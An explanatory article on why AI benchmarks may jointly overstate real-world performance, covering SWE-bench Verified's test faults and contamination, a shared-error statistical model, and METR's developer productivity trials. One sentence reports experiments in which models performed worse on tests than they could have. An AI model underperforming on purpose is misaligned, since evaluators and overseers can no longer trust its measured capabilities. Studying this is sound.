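# How the shared format of AI benchmarks can overstate real-world performance

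## The format most AI benchmarks share, and why many can be wrong together

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers usually report the percentage of tasks a model got right. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) define benchmarks similarly in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, and add that a high score is meaningful only if the benchmark has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Companies publish benchmark scores with each new model, and people who decide on funding, regulation and safety spending rely on them.

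A single benchmark can mislead because its answer key contains mistakes or because the questions were in a model's training data. The usual protection is to trust what many benchmarks agree on, which works as long as their errors are unrelated. But most benchmarks consist of short, fully specified, self-contained tasks that are graded automatically. If this shared format suits AI systems better than real work does, many benchmarks will overstate real-world performance at the same time, a problem known here as correlated overstatement.

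### One task from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about eighteen months as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project in which someone reported a fault (an "issue") and someone else submitted a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it.

One of the 500 involves Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern, which wrongly accepted names ending in a line break because the pattern ended in `$`. In Python, a `$` there matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break, whereas `\Z` matches only the true end. The original fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places.

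To test an AI system on this problem, an evaluator gives it the text of the issue and a copy of Django from just before the repair. The system usually works as an agent, a model running in a loop with tools, so it can open files, edit them and run the code over many steps. Once it submits a change, a program runs two groups of tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For Django, such a test would try a username ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. The second group passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the repair has broken nothing else. The agent has access to neither group. If every test passes, the problem counts as solved, without any person reading the change. The score is the share of the 500 problems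 solved, and the best score in February 2026 was 80.9%.

The tests can also fail a correct solution. One problem comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, and its tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that repairs the fault properly but picks another name will fail. Engineers working for OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. They picked those problems because a model struggled with them, so the rate across all 500 is probably a good deal lower. Exposure to the problems in training, by contrast, raised scores. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair for the Django problem, down to the line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identification number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on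 the benchmark. Averaging over many benchmarks would smooth out the faults particular to each one, but it is harder to avoid the effects of the format, which most of them share.

### Why builders choose this format

The Django problem has all four features. It is short, because the repair changes only two lines. It is fully specified, because the issue describes what goes wrong and the tests define what counts as right. It is self-contained, because the copy of the code includes everything the agent needs, and nobody has to ask a colleague what the project's users expect. It is also graded automatically, by a program. Many newer benchmarks use a second AI model to compare an answer with a key or a list of criteria. This is still automatic grading, since no qualified person decides whether the work is fit for use.

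Benchmark builders have good reasons for using this format, and the most obvious is money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which agents wrote a compiler for the C programming language, at about $20,000. The paper's own test, in which an agent built and published a simple iPhone app, cost about $1,000. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, uses around 1,000 runs to assess a single model, six on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At $1,000 a run, that would cost a million dollars per model.

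Human graders are expensive too. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider expert judgement the best form of human evaluation but rule it out for continuous testing because it costs too much and takes too long. They write that, in practice, experts mostly serve to calibrate cheaper methods. OpenAI's audit, for example, had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems, for a total of more than 800 separate reviews.

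A benchmark should also give the same work the same score every time, in any lab, because otherwise nobody could use it to rank models. Even small differences in how a test is run can make scores hard to compare. For example, Surge AI built GDP.pdf, a test of 100 tasks about long professional documents. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but extracts the text differently and uses a different AI judge, and it warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's. Scores would be much harder to compare if the tasks involved a live customer or a changing website.

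The format also makes comparisons between people and AI agents fairer. METR hires skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the agents, and keeps the tasks self-contained and well specified so that neither side suffers from a lack of background. METR acknowledges that this makes the tasks unlike most real work, which draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code.

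Benchmark builders could have arrived at this design independently, since they all face the same costs and the same demand for a fair ranking. We should therefore expect their errors to be related. Kapoor and colleagues are willing to give up standardisation in their own tests because they think it is one of the things that limit the validity of benchmarks.

### How uniform the field is

Eight benchmarks prominent in 2025 and 2026 show how closely the field follows the format. Human completion times are hard to find, and Artificial Analysis lists none for the tests it runs. SWE-bench Verified includes engineers' time estimates, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR used to check their own results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The figure for OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, comes from Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. Benchmark builders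 don't publish measures of how complete their instructions are or how much context a task needs, so those two columns are based on the published descriptions.

| Benchmark | Typical human time per task | Instructions | Outside context | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (1,000 expert-level questions) | Not given | Complete | None | AI model with an answer key |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | About 2 minutes | Complete | None | Program |
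| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | Mostly under an hour, by estimate | Issue text, sometimes incomplete | Little; code supplied | Hidden tests |
| METR's suite (software, machine learning, cybersecurity) | Seconds to many hours, mostly measured | Complete | None, by design | Program |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 command-line tasks) | Not given | Complete | None | Tests, all of which must pass |
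| FrontierCode 2.0 (132 changes to open-source projects) | Not given | States the change wanted | Little; code supplied | Hidden tests, plus an AI model with a list of criteria |
| AA-Briefcase (91 tasks in simulated business projects) | Not given; 2 to 5 tasks make up a simulated week | Task description and names of required files | None; source files supplied | Panel of AI models |
| GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations) | Hours | Written brief | Little; reference files supplied | Human experts |

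Benchmark tasks have changed most in length. METR's longest tasks and those in GDPval and AA-Briefcase are all much longer than a two-minute exercise, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a general shift in its index towards tasks for agents. The other three features have changed less. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files, yet the agent does each task in a separate run, cannot ask anyone questions, and in later weeks may receive a standard set of earlier results in place of its own. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 250 industry experts to build long professional tasks, but still required outcomes to be verifiable.

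Grading shows the least change. Programs or AI models grade all nine evaluations in the current version of the Artificial Analysis index. FrontierCode 2.0 comes closest to the aim of human review, since its builders worked with maintainers and want to know whether a maintainer would merge the change, but an AI model applies the criteria. GDPval, which uses human graders, is the exception in the table, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version with AI graders. The same task can therefore fit the format or not, depending on who runs it.

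Broader surveys also support this, with some caveats. Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents and found none that met all six of their criteria. This is weaker evidence than it first looks, because two of the criteria, fairness measures and relevance to government work, have little to do with the format. Rystrøm and colleagues also cite more relevant earlier findings that only about 30% of benchmarks include realistic settings and more than 80% report only exact-match accuracy.

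### Averaging does not remove a shared error

A simple model shows what follows. Write the score on benchmark $i$ as

$$\text{score}_i = U + S + E_i$$

where $U$ is real usefulness, $S$ is the error that comes from the shared format, and $E_i$ is the error peculiar to benchmark $i$, all in percentage points. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the shared error (roughly, how far off it could plausibly be) and $e$ the standard deviation of each peculiar error, and suppose that all the errors are independent of one another. The average of $n$ benchmarks is then

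$$U + S + \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n}{n}$$

The peculiar errors partly cancel. The shared error is in every score, so it comes through the averaging untouched, and the variance of the total error is

$$s^2 + \frac{e^2}{n}$$

If $s = e = 10$ points, the standard deviation of the error is $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1 points, with one benchmark. It falls to 11.0 with five and to $\sqrt{104}$, or 10.2, with twenty-five. No number of benchmarks will bring it below 10. Without the shared error, twenty-five benchmarks would cut a 10-point error to 2.

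This problem can't be seen in the benchmark scores. Subtracting one score from another cancels both $U$ and $S$, leaving only $E_i - E_j$, so the spread among twenty-five scores can be used to estimate $e$ but not $s$. An analyst who calculated a margin of error from that spread would get 2 points, when the true figure is five times as large.

The model is crude, because real benchmarks do not share a scale and some errors affect only one group of them, such as those built from public code. $S$ can also be negative. Kapoor and colleagues list ways in which benchmarks understate AI: an agent may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), hit a limit on requests, or have too small a budget. These complications don't make averaging work any better, but they do mean that researchers have to determine the sign and size of the shared error case by case.

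Benchmarks agree closely with one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores using one capability number for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve and equals 50% where capability matches difficulty. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.81). The capability number also tracked METR's time horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85 on a logarithmic scale), which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent completes half the time.

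This does not confirm that the scores are right, because METR's tasks share the benchmarks' format. Whatever raises a model's scores on all benchmarks also raises its capability number, whether it is real ability or an advantage that only the format confers. Similarly, the statistical fit stays exactly as good if one adds the same constant to every capability and every difficulty, so Ho and colleagues had to set the zero by hand, at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. The choice of zero does not affect comparisons between models, which were their aim. Judging usefulness requires a measurement from outside the format, such as asking maintainers whether they would merge the code or clients whether they would pay for the work.

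### Errors in level and errors in trend

The shared error might stay constant over the years, or it might change. Which of these happens matters a lot to anyone who uses benchmarks to predict when AI will reach some valuable or dangerous ability.

Suppose scores stand at 60 and rise by 10 points a year, and the ability in question arrives when real usefulness reaches 80. A careful outside comparison finds that usefulness today is 50. If scores always overstate usefulness by the same amount, the gap will stay at 10 points. A forecaster who subtracts 10 from every score will correctly predict that the ability will arrive in three years.

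If the gap instead widens by 5 points a year, usefulness rises by only 5 points a year and takes six years to reach 80, while the corrected forecast is still three. If the gap narrows by 5 points a year, usefulness rises by 15 and reaches 80 in two years, so institutions that planned for three are a year late. All three cases have the same 10-point gap today, so telling them apart requires repeating the comparison with later models. One measurement is enough to correct for a constant gap, but the correction for a changing gap has to be updated.

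Agreement among benchmarks doesn't confirm the trend in AI performance, just as it doesn't confirm the level. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) found similar trends in other areas, including scientific questions, computer use and self-driving, though METR warned that each result was noisy. The trends for the question-and-answer and computer tasks would have looked just as similar if a format error had been growing in both at the same time.

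### Three meanings of "useful"

Real usefulness, $U$, can mean what an agent does alone, which is what nearly all benchmarks measure. It can also mean uplift, the change in what people achieve, or in how fast they achieve it, when they are allowed to use AI. Or it can mean what an organisation gains in output, cost or profit.

What an agent can do alone may overstate or understate how much it helps people. If an agent completes 70% of a firm's programming tasks correctly, the programmers may save much less time than that suggests, because they have to read everything to find the other 30%. They may also save more, since a person can often fix a half-right answer that a benchmark would score as zero. In either case, the firm may gain little if the work then sits in a queue. In the iPhone test by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent needed about 45 minutes to build the app and submit it, and Apple's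 decision came ten days later. An agent ten times as fast would have brought the launch forward by less than an hour. So a disappointing trial of uplift does not on its own prove that a benchmark overstated what the agent can do alone.

For the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 experts reviewed evidence published before December 2025, with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release are a poor guide to how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. It is more cautious about the direction of the error, saying that test results often seem to overstate practical utility because the tests miss the full complexity of real tasks. It notes that the software tasks behind METR's trend don't involve limited resources,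 incomplete information or coordination between agents, which "may overstate progress". This could mean that the tasks overstate how capable systems are, how fast they are improving, or both.

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on uplift inconclusive. They cite one study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. They report that many studies found AI helped, but that experienced developers in one trial worked 19% more slowly with it. They also report experiments in which models did worse on tests than they could have, so the scores understated their ability.

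The review is the broadest expert statement on whether benchmarks overstate real-world performance, and it leans towards the view that they do. But it adds no measurements of its own, and none of its evidence concerns models released in 2026. Kapoor and Anson Ho were both members of its writing group, so their papers and the review are not fully independent.

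## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI

METR ran the trial that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on their own projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial measured how AI affected the developers' speed, so it doesn't directly show what an agent can do alone. But it took place in the first half of 2025, when AI models were already doing well on coding benchmarks, and both the developers and outside experts expected AI to speed up the work.

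### How the trial worked

The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including the Haskell compiler and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

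Each developer first listed issues they wanted to work on anyway, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked them to split long issues into pieces of two hours or less where they could. The developers then forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. After they had made their forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each issue.

If the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Otherwise they had to avoid generative AI, including autocompletion, but could still use search engines. METR gave each developer a short training call and access to Cursor Pro. This code editor has a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. Most of the AI work used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

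Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they actively worked on each issue, including any time spent on changes a reviewer requested after they submitted a pull request. The reported times therefore cover the work needed to satisfy human review, whereas the tests in SWE-bench Verified check only whether the code behaves correctly. The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

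### Why METR fixed the tasks in advance

Earlier studies of coding assistants had mostly found large gains. According to a review by Becker and colleagues, programmers were 56% faster with AI in a study by Sida Peng and colleagues, and 21% faster in one by Elise Paradis and colleagues. But both studies used artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript that would pass a set of automatic tests, which they could see. That task has all four features of the shared format, so the agreement between the study's result and benchmarks is weak evidence that either reflects ordinary work.

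Other researchers studied real work but measured output by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, for example, found a 26% increase in output. AI can raise these counts without getting more done. It may write ten lines where a person would write five, or a developer may split one change into three pull requests. Steve Newman's *Not So Fast* (2025) also criticizes the 26% figure because developers in that study defined their tasks after they knew whether they would have AI. Newman co-founded Google Docs and gave METR feedback on its paper.

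Developers in METR's trial wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Allowing for the extra time they took, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so a study that counted lines might have reported a productivity gain from the same trial. The 47% difference is not statistically significant, because line counts vary greatly from issue to issue, but it illustrates why METR held the task constant and measured the time.

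### From working times to an estimate

The quantity that METR wanted was the proportional change in working time:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI barred}} - 1$$

A value of −0.5 would mean that issues took half as long with AI, and a value of 1 that they took twice as long. The observed average time was 34% longer with AI, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group. Before the flips, developers had forecast that these issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, but it still makes the 34% figure overstate the slowdown from AI.

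To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that issue $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affected the time. If two issues have the same forecast but AI was allowed on only one, the terms in $\alpha$ and $F_i$ cancel, and the expected difference in log time is $\beta$. The proportional change in time is then $e^\beta - 1$, so an estimate of about 0.174 for $\beta$ means that issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

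Most of the drop from 34% to 19% comes from the difference in difficulty. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the average forecasts (116/106) gives a slowdown of about 22%. The rest of the drop probably comes from using logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long issues. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't bias the comparison, because the developers made them before they knew which issues would allow AI.

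### The result and the forecasts

Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI, so they got about 16% less done per hour. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

Both the developers and outside experts wrongly expected AI to save time. The developers forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the projects and of the developers' experience with AI tools, and offered them money for accurate answers. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts 38%.

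In a later post about how it had presented the trial, METR explained that the evidence that developers misjudged AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The lower end of the confidence interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but still far from the 20% saving that developers thought they had made. METR also expected the misjudgement to be more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. If so, surveys of programmers are a poor way to check whether benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness.

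The developers had some idea of which work suited AI, but they overestimated how much it would help overall. Their forecasts of how long issues would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. AI also did not slow them down on the issues where they expected it to save the most time, a third or more.

### What the screen recordings show

To find out how developers spent their time, METR had people watch 128 of the recordings, totaling 143 hours, and label what the developer was doing at each point, to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues then removed recordings with technical faults, cheating, or a length too different from the reported time, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

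When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time writing prompts, about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more of the time. Newman suggests that waiting may have broken their concentration.

Developers spent some of their reviewing time on code they then rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated, and one wrote that he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve an issue with AI before he discarded the changes and did it himself. The code they accepted often needed major changes, according to 56% of developers.

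The labelled recordings are a better guide to small delays than to large ones. METR labelled the shorter recordings first to get through more of them, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set as a result. The percentages therefore can't be added up to explain the 19% slowdown.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of issues. They judged that five probably contributed. The table shows their main evidence for each factor and whether it is missing from benchmarks.

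| Likely factor | Main evidence | Missing from benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the project well | Larger slowdown on issues of a kind they knew well | Yes. METR's human comparisons use skilled people who are new to the task |
| Projects are large and complex | Developers' comments that AI did worse in such code | Mostly, although SWE-bench Verified uses real projects such as Django |
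| Important context is unwritten | Developers' comments that AI lacked knowledge they had | Yes. Tasks are designed to include what the agent needs |
| AI output is unreliable | Fewer than 44% of suggestions accepted | Partly. Scores count failures but not the time people spend finding and repairing them |
| Developers are too optimistic about AI | Forecasts and later estimates of a saving | No. This is a mistake by the user and has nothing to do with task design |

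The evidence for these factors varies in strength. The evidence for familiarity includes ratings that developers gave before they knew whether they could use AI on an issue, though METR collected these only for the second half of the issues. The developers' notes also suggest that familiarity mattered. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code is saved or shared) thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that in a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

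The evidence that project size contributed to the slowdown is weaker, since it consists of developers' comments and earlier studies that found gains on smaller projects. The evidence for unwritten context also relies on comments. One developer said a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, which the AI could not have known about. Becker and colleagues call all this evidence speculative because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

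Developers could always choose not to use AI, so if they had judged its effect correctly and cared only about speed, it should not have slowed them down. Their familiarity with the code, the size of the codebases, unwritten context and unreliable output can explain why AI failed to save time, but not why developers kept using it when working without it would have been faster. They may have been over-optimistic and wrongly believed that it was helping, or they may have found working with it more pleasant. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

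Only part of the trial's result can count against benchmarks. A forecaster who trusted benchmark scores and expected AI to save 39% of developers' time was wrong by 58 percentage points, because the developers took 19% longer with it. The 39 points between the expected saving and no saving might reflect things that benchmarks leave out. The other 19 points depend on developers choosing a slower way to work, which even a perfect measure of the agent's abilities would not have predicted.

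The evidence went against six of the other factors. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still showed a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause. The slowdown was 21% among developers who had completed every issue they were supposed to, so abandoned issues are also unlikely to be the cause. Becker and colleagues found little sign that cheating, outdated models, their time measurements or their statistical method could explain the result.

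The researchers could not determine whether the other ten factors contributed to the slowdown. Three concern the work itself: whether the issues were typical, whether AI tempted developers to do more than an issue required, and whether the first version of their code was worse with AI. Three concern the developers' behavior: whether they overused AI because they were in an experiment, worked on the issues that allowed AI at less productive times, or accepted slower work because it was easier. The trial may also have attracted developers who were less keen on AI. The last three concern the tools: how skilfully developers used them, how long they waited for output, and whether Cursor made the best use of the models.

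### Objections to the trial

The trial's sample of 16 developers was small. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the study a randomised controlled trial, because it had no separate control group and the same people worked under both conditions. METR replies that it randomised issues, of which there were 246. Comparing developers with themselves also stops differences in skill between two groups from distorting the result.

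But issues completed by the same developer are not independent evidence. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this. Most gave similar confidence intervals, but the interval became somewhat wider when they repeatedly resampled developers and then each developer's issues. The original interval starts at only 2%, so a wider one could include zero. The number of issues per developer also varied from 2 to 28. It is therefore risky to treat the 19% slowdown as a figure for experienced developers in general, although it would take a much larger error to turn the result into the time saving that people had expected.

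Another objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. In a blog post named after the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Simon Willison points out that 56% of them had never used Cursor before the trial. He thinks AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, so the developers may still have been learning during the trial. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was faster with AI.

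A later correction removed that last piece of evidence. A second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and including him in the experienced group lowers its estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and the result barely changed when Becker and colleagues left out each person's first eight AI issues.

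Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead researchers, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools than the trial's developers did. He also noted that over 90% of the developers had prompted language models before, and that prompting was the only skill most outside reviewers had raised as a concern before they knew the result. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial could not test. A few weeks of practice clearly made little difference, but the trial provides almost no evidence about people who have worked with agents every day for a year.

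The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, so they might have misreported them. For issues that also had screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the reported times. About 12% of the issues had not been through review by the end of the trial, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time spent on changes after review. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions that favoured one side or the other.

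Developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry on either group of issues. This would distort the comparison only if it slowed them more when they had AI. Newman also considers whether developers tried especially hard to beat the AI when they had to work without it. One would expect any such effort to fade as the novelty wore off, but no fading appeared.

METR and its critics largely agree that the setting was unusual. The developers were among the leading contributors to old, complex projects with strict rules on style, testing and documentation. They could do the work quickly by hand, and they had to fix AI code that would have been good enough elsewhere. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also list claims the trial does not support, including that AI fails to speed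 up most software developers.

### How the result can fit with the benchmarks

In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk for software engineers, Joel Becker (2025) considers how the slowdown and the high benchmark scores could both be real. He raises three types of possible explanation: the trial understated what AI could do, benchmarks overstate it, or the two measured different kinds of work.

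The best reason to think the trial understated AI is that it involved little elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. METR puts a lot of effort and computing into this when it tests models, while someone using Cursor in early 2025 usually had a model write no more than a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Becker and colleagues suggest that running many attempts and picking the best might have made the tools more reliable, but they didn't test this, so it is unknown whether the same models could have saved time. However, they point out that earlier studies found gains with equally modest use of the models.

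Two of Becker's explanations would mean that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. The first is that AI may need to be much more reliable to save time than to get a good score. He suggests that it might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking, although the trial did not measure this. The second is that code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) also proposes that automatic grading helps explain the gap, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and many of the trial's issues took about that long.

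It is also possible that a benchmark is right about the agent and still misleading about uplift. Suppose a developer spends $c$ minutes prompting an AI, waiting for it and checking the result, which is usable with probability $p$. If it isn't usable, the developer does the work by hand in $h$ minutes. The expected time is

$$c + (1-p)h$$

which is shorter than $h$ only if $c$ is less than $ph$. Take an AI that succeeds half the time and costs 15 minutes per attempt. A newcomer who would need 60 minutes by hand will need 45 on average with the AI, a saving of 25%. A maintainer who would need 20 minutes by hand will need 25, which is 25% longer. The AI's success rate is 50% in both cases, so a benchmark score could not tell them apart.

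Becker describes another delay that this calculation leaves out. If the AI does one part of a job and the developer has to do the next, the developer may first need to work out what the AI did. Doing both parts by hand can then be quicker, even if the AI is faster at the first. This problem doesn't arise in benchmarks with self-contained tasks.

The developers' familiarity with the code also complicates the comparison with time horizons. The trial's issues averaged two hours for these developers, whereas METR bases its horizons on newcomers' times. A newcomer might have needed much longer. If so, many of the issues would be well beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, and the trial's result would conflict less with that horizon. But this probably isn't the full explanation, because when METR later ran an agent on 18 of the issues, the agent passed the tests about as often as its time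 horizon would suggest.

The trial can't show much about the effects of long or vaguely specified tasks. Its issues were fairly short because METR had asked developers to split up long ones, and developers said they were smaller than their usual work. Splitting them may also have made them clearer than usual. The trial is more informative about the effects of needing to know the project and satisfy human reviewers, which were the main ways its issues differed from benchmark tasks.

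The developers worked on most of the issues in February and March 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the finding a snapshot of AI at that time in one specific setting. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but said in February 2026 that it considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

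## What happened when the developer trial was repeated

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results of METR's second trial and explained why they distrusted those results. As in the first trial, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

The data cover 57 developers, 143 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. It paid everyone $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. By then, many developers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task for some time without supervision.

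### The two estimates

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time.

The returning developers' 18% saving and the first trial's 19% slowdown do not establish that AI's effect reversed within a year. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, and the ten who did had to be willing to do about half their tasks without AI. The two trials' confidence intervals also overlap slightly, as both include slowdowns of 2% to 9%. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of its conversations with participants. It considers the new data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

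### Why METR distrusts its own data

The first problem was that more developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the trial. The lower pay probably put some people off too, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason.

Those who did take part became choosier about their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Including such tasks would have raised the estimated time saving.

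Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would look less helpful than it was.

Even finished tasks were hard to time. A developer might give an agent a task and work on something unrelated until the agent finished. Counting the whole wait would make the task look slow, while counting only the minutes spent typing prompts might leave out the effort of switching between tasks. Some developers also said the finished work differed in quality, such as in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, and comparing times would not capture those differences.

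METR considers the missing developers and tasks the most serious of these problems and believes its estimates probably understate the true saving. It also notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

### How withheld tasks change the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, six of them take 57 minutes each and the other four take 20 minutes each. Together, the ten tasks take 600 minutes by hand and 422 minutes with AI, so AI saves about 30% of the time.

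If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining six take 360 minutes by hand and 342 with AI, a saving of 5%. Withholding only two of the four would give an estimate of 20%. In both cases the random assignment works perfectly, but the trial measures the effect of AI only on the tasks that the developer submitted. Collecting more tasks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

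A blogger's reanalysis of METR's data suggests how large this error could be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated an overall time saving of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing from the data and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%.

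TFD presents this as a rough exercise because nobody has data on the missing tasks. The assumptions deliberately favour a large saving, but the saving on the missing tasks might still have been larger than on any task in the sample. One developer guessed that an issue would take two hours instead of 20, which would be a 90% saving, but developers in the first trial had guessed badly.

### Transcripts, surveys and merged code

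As developers became less willing to work without AI, researchers looked for methods that did not require them to. Amy Deng at METR used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model, GPT-5, read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time each person spent working with Claude Code, which she measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

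The resulting time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. The person with the highest factor usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents. Running agents in parallel can raise the factor a lot. If someone spends ten minutes instructing three agents and each does work that would take a person an hour, the factor is 18. People in METR's trials worked on one issue at a time, so the trials may have missed some of this benefit.

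Deng nevertheless treats these factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the staff became, partly because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour. It would have taken ten hours by hand, but the researcher would never have spent more than an hour on it without AI. The time factor is 10, yet the researcher has gained almost nothing. In a check of eight pull requests by one staff member, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

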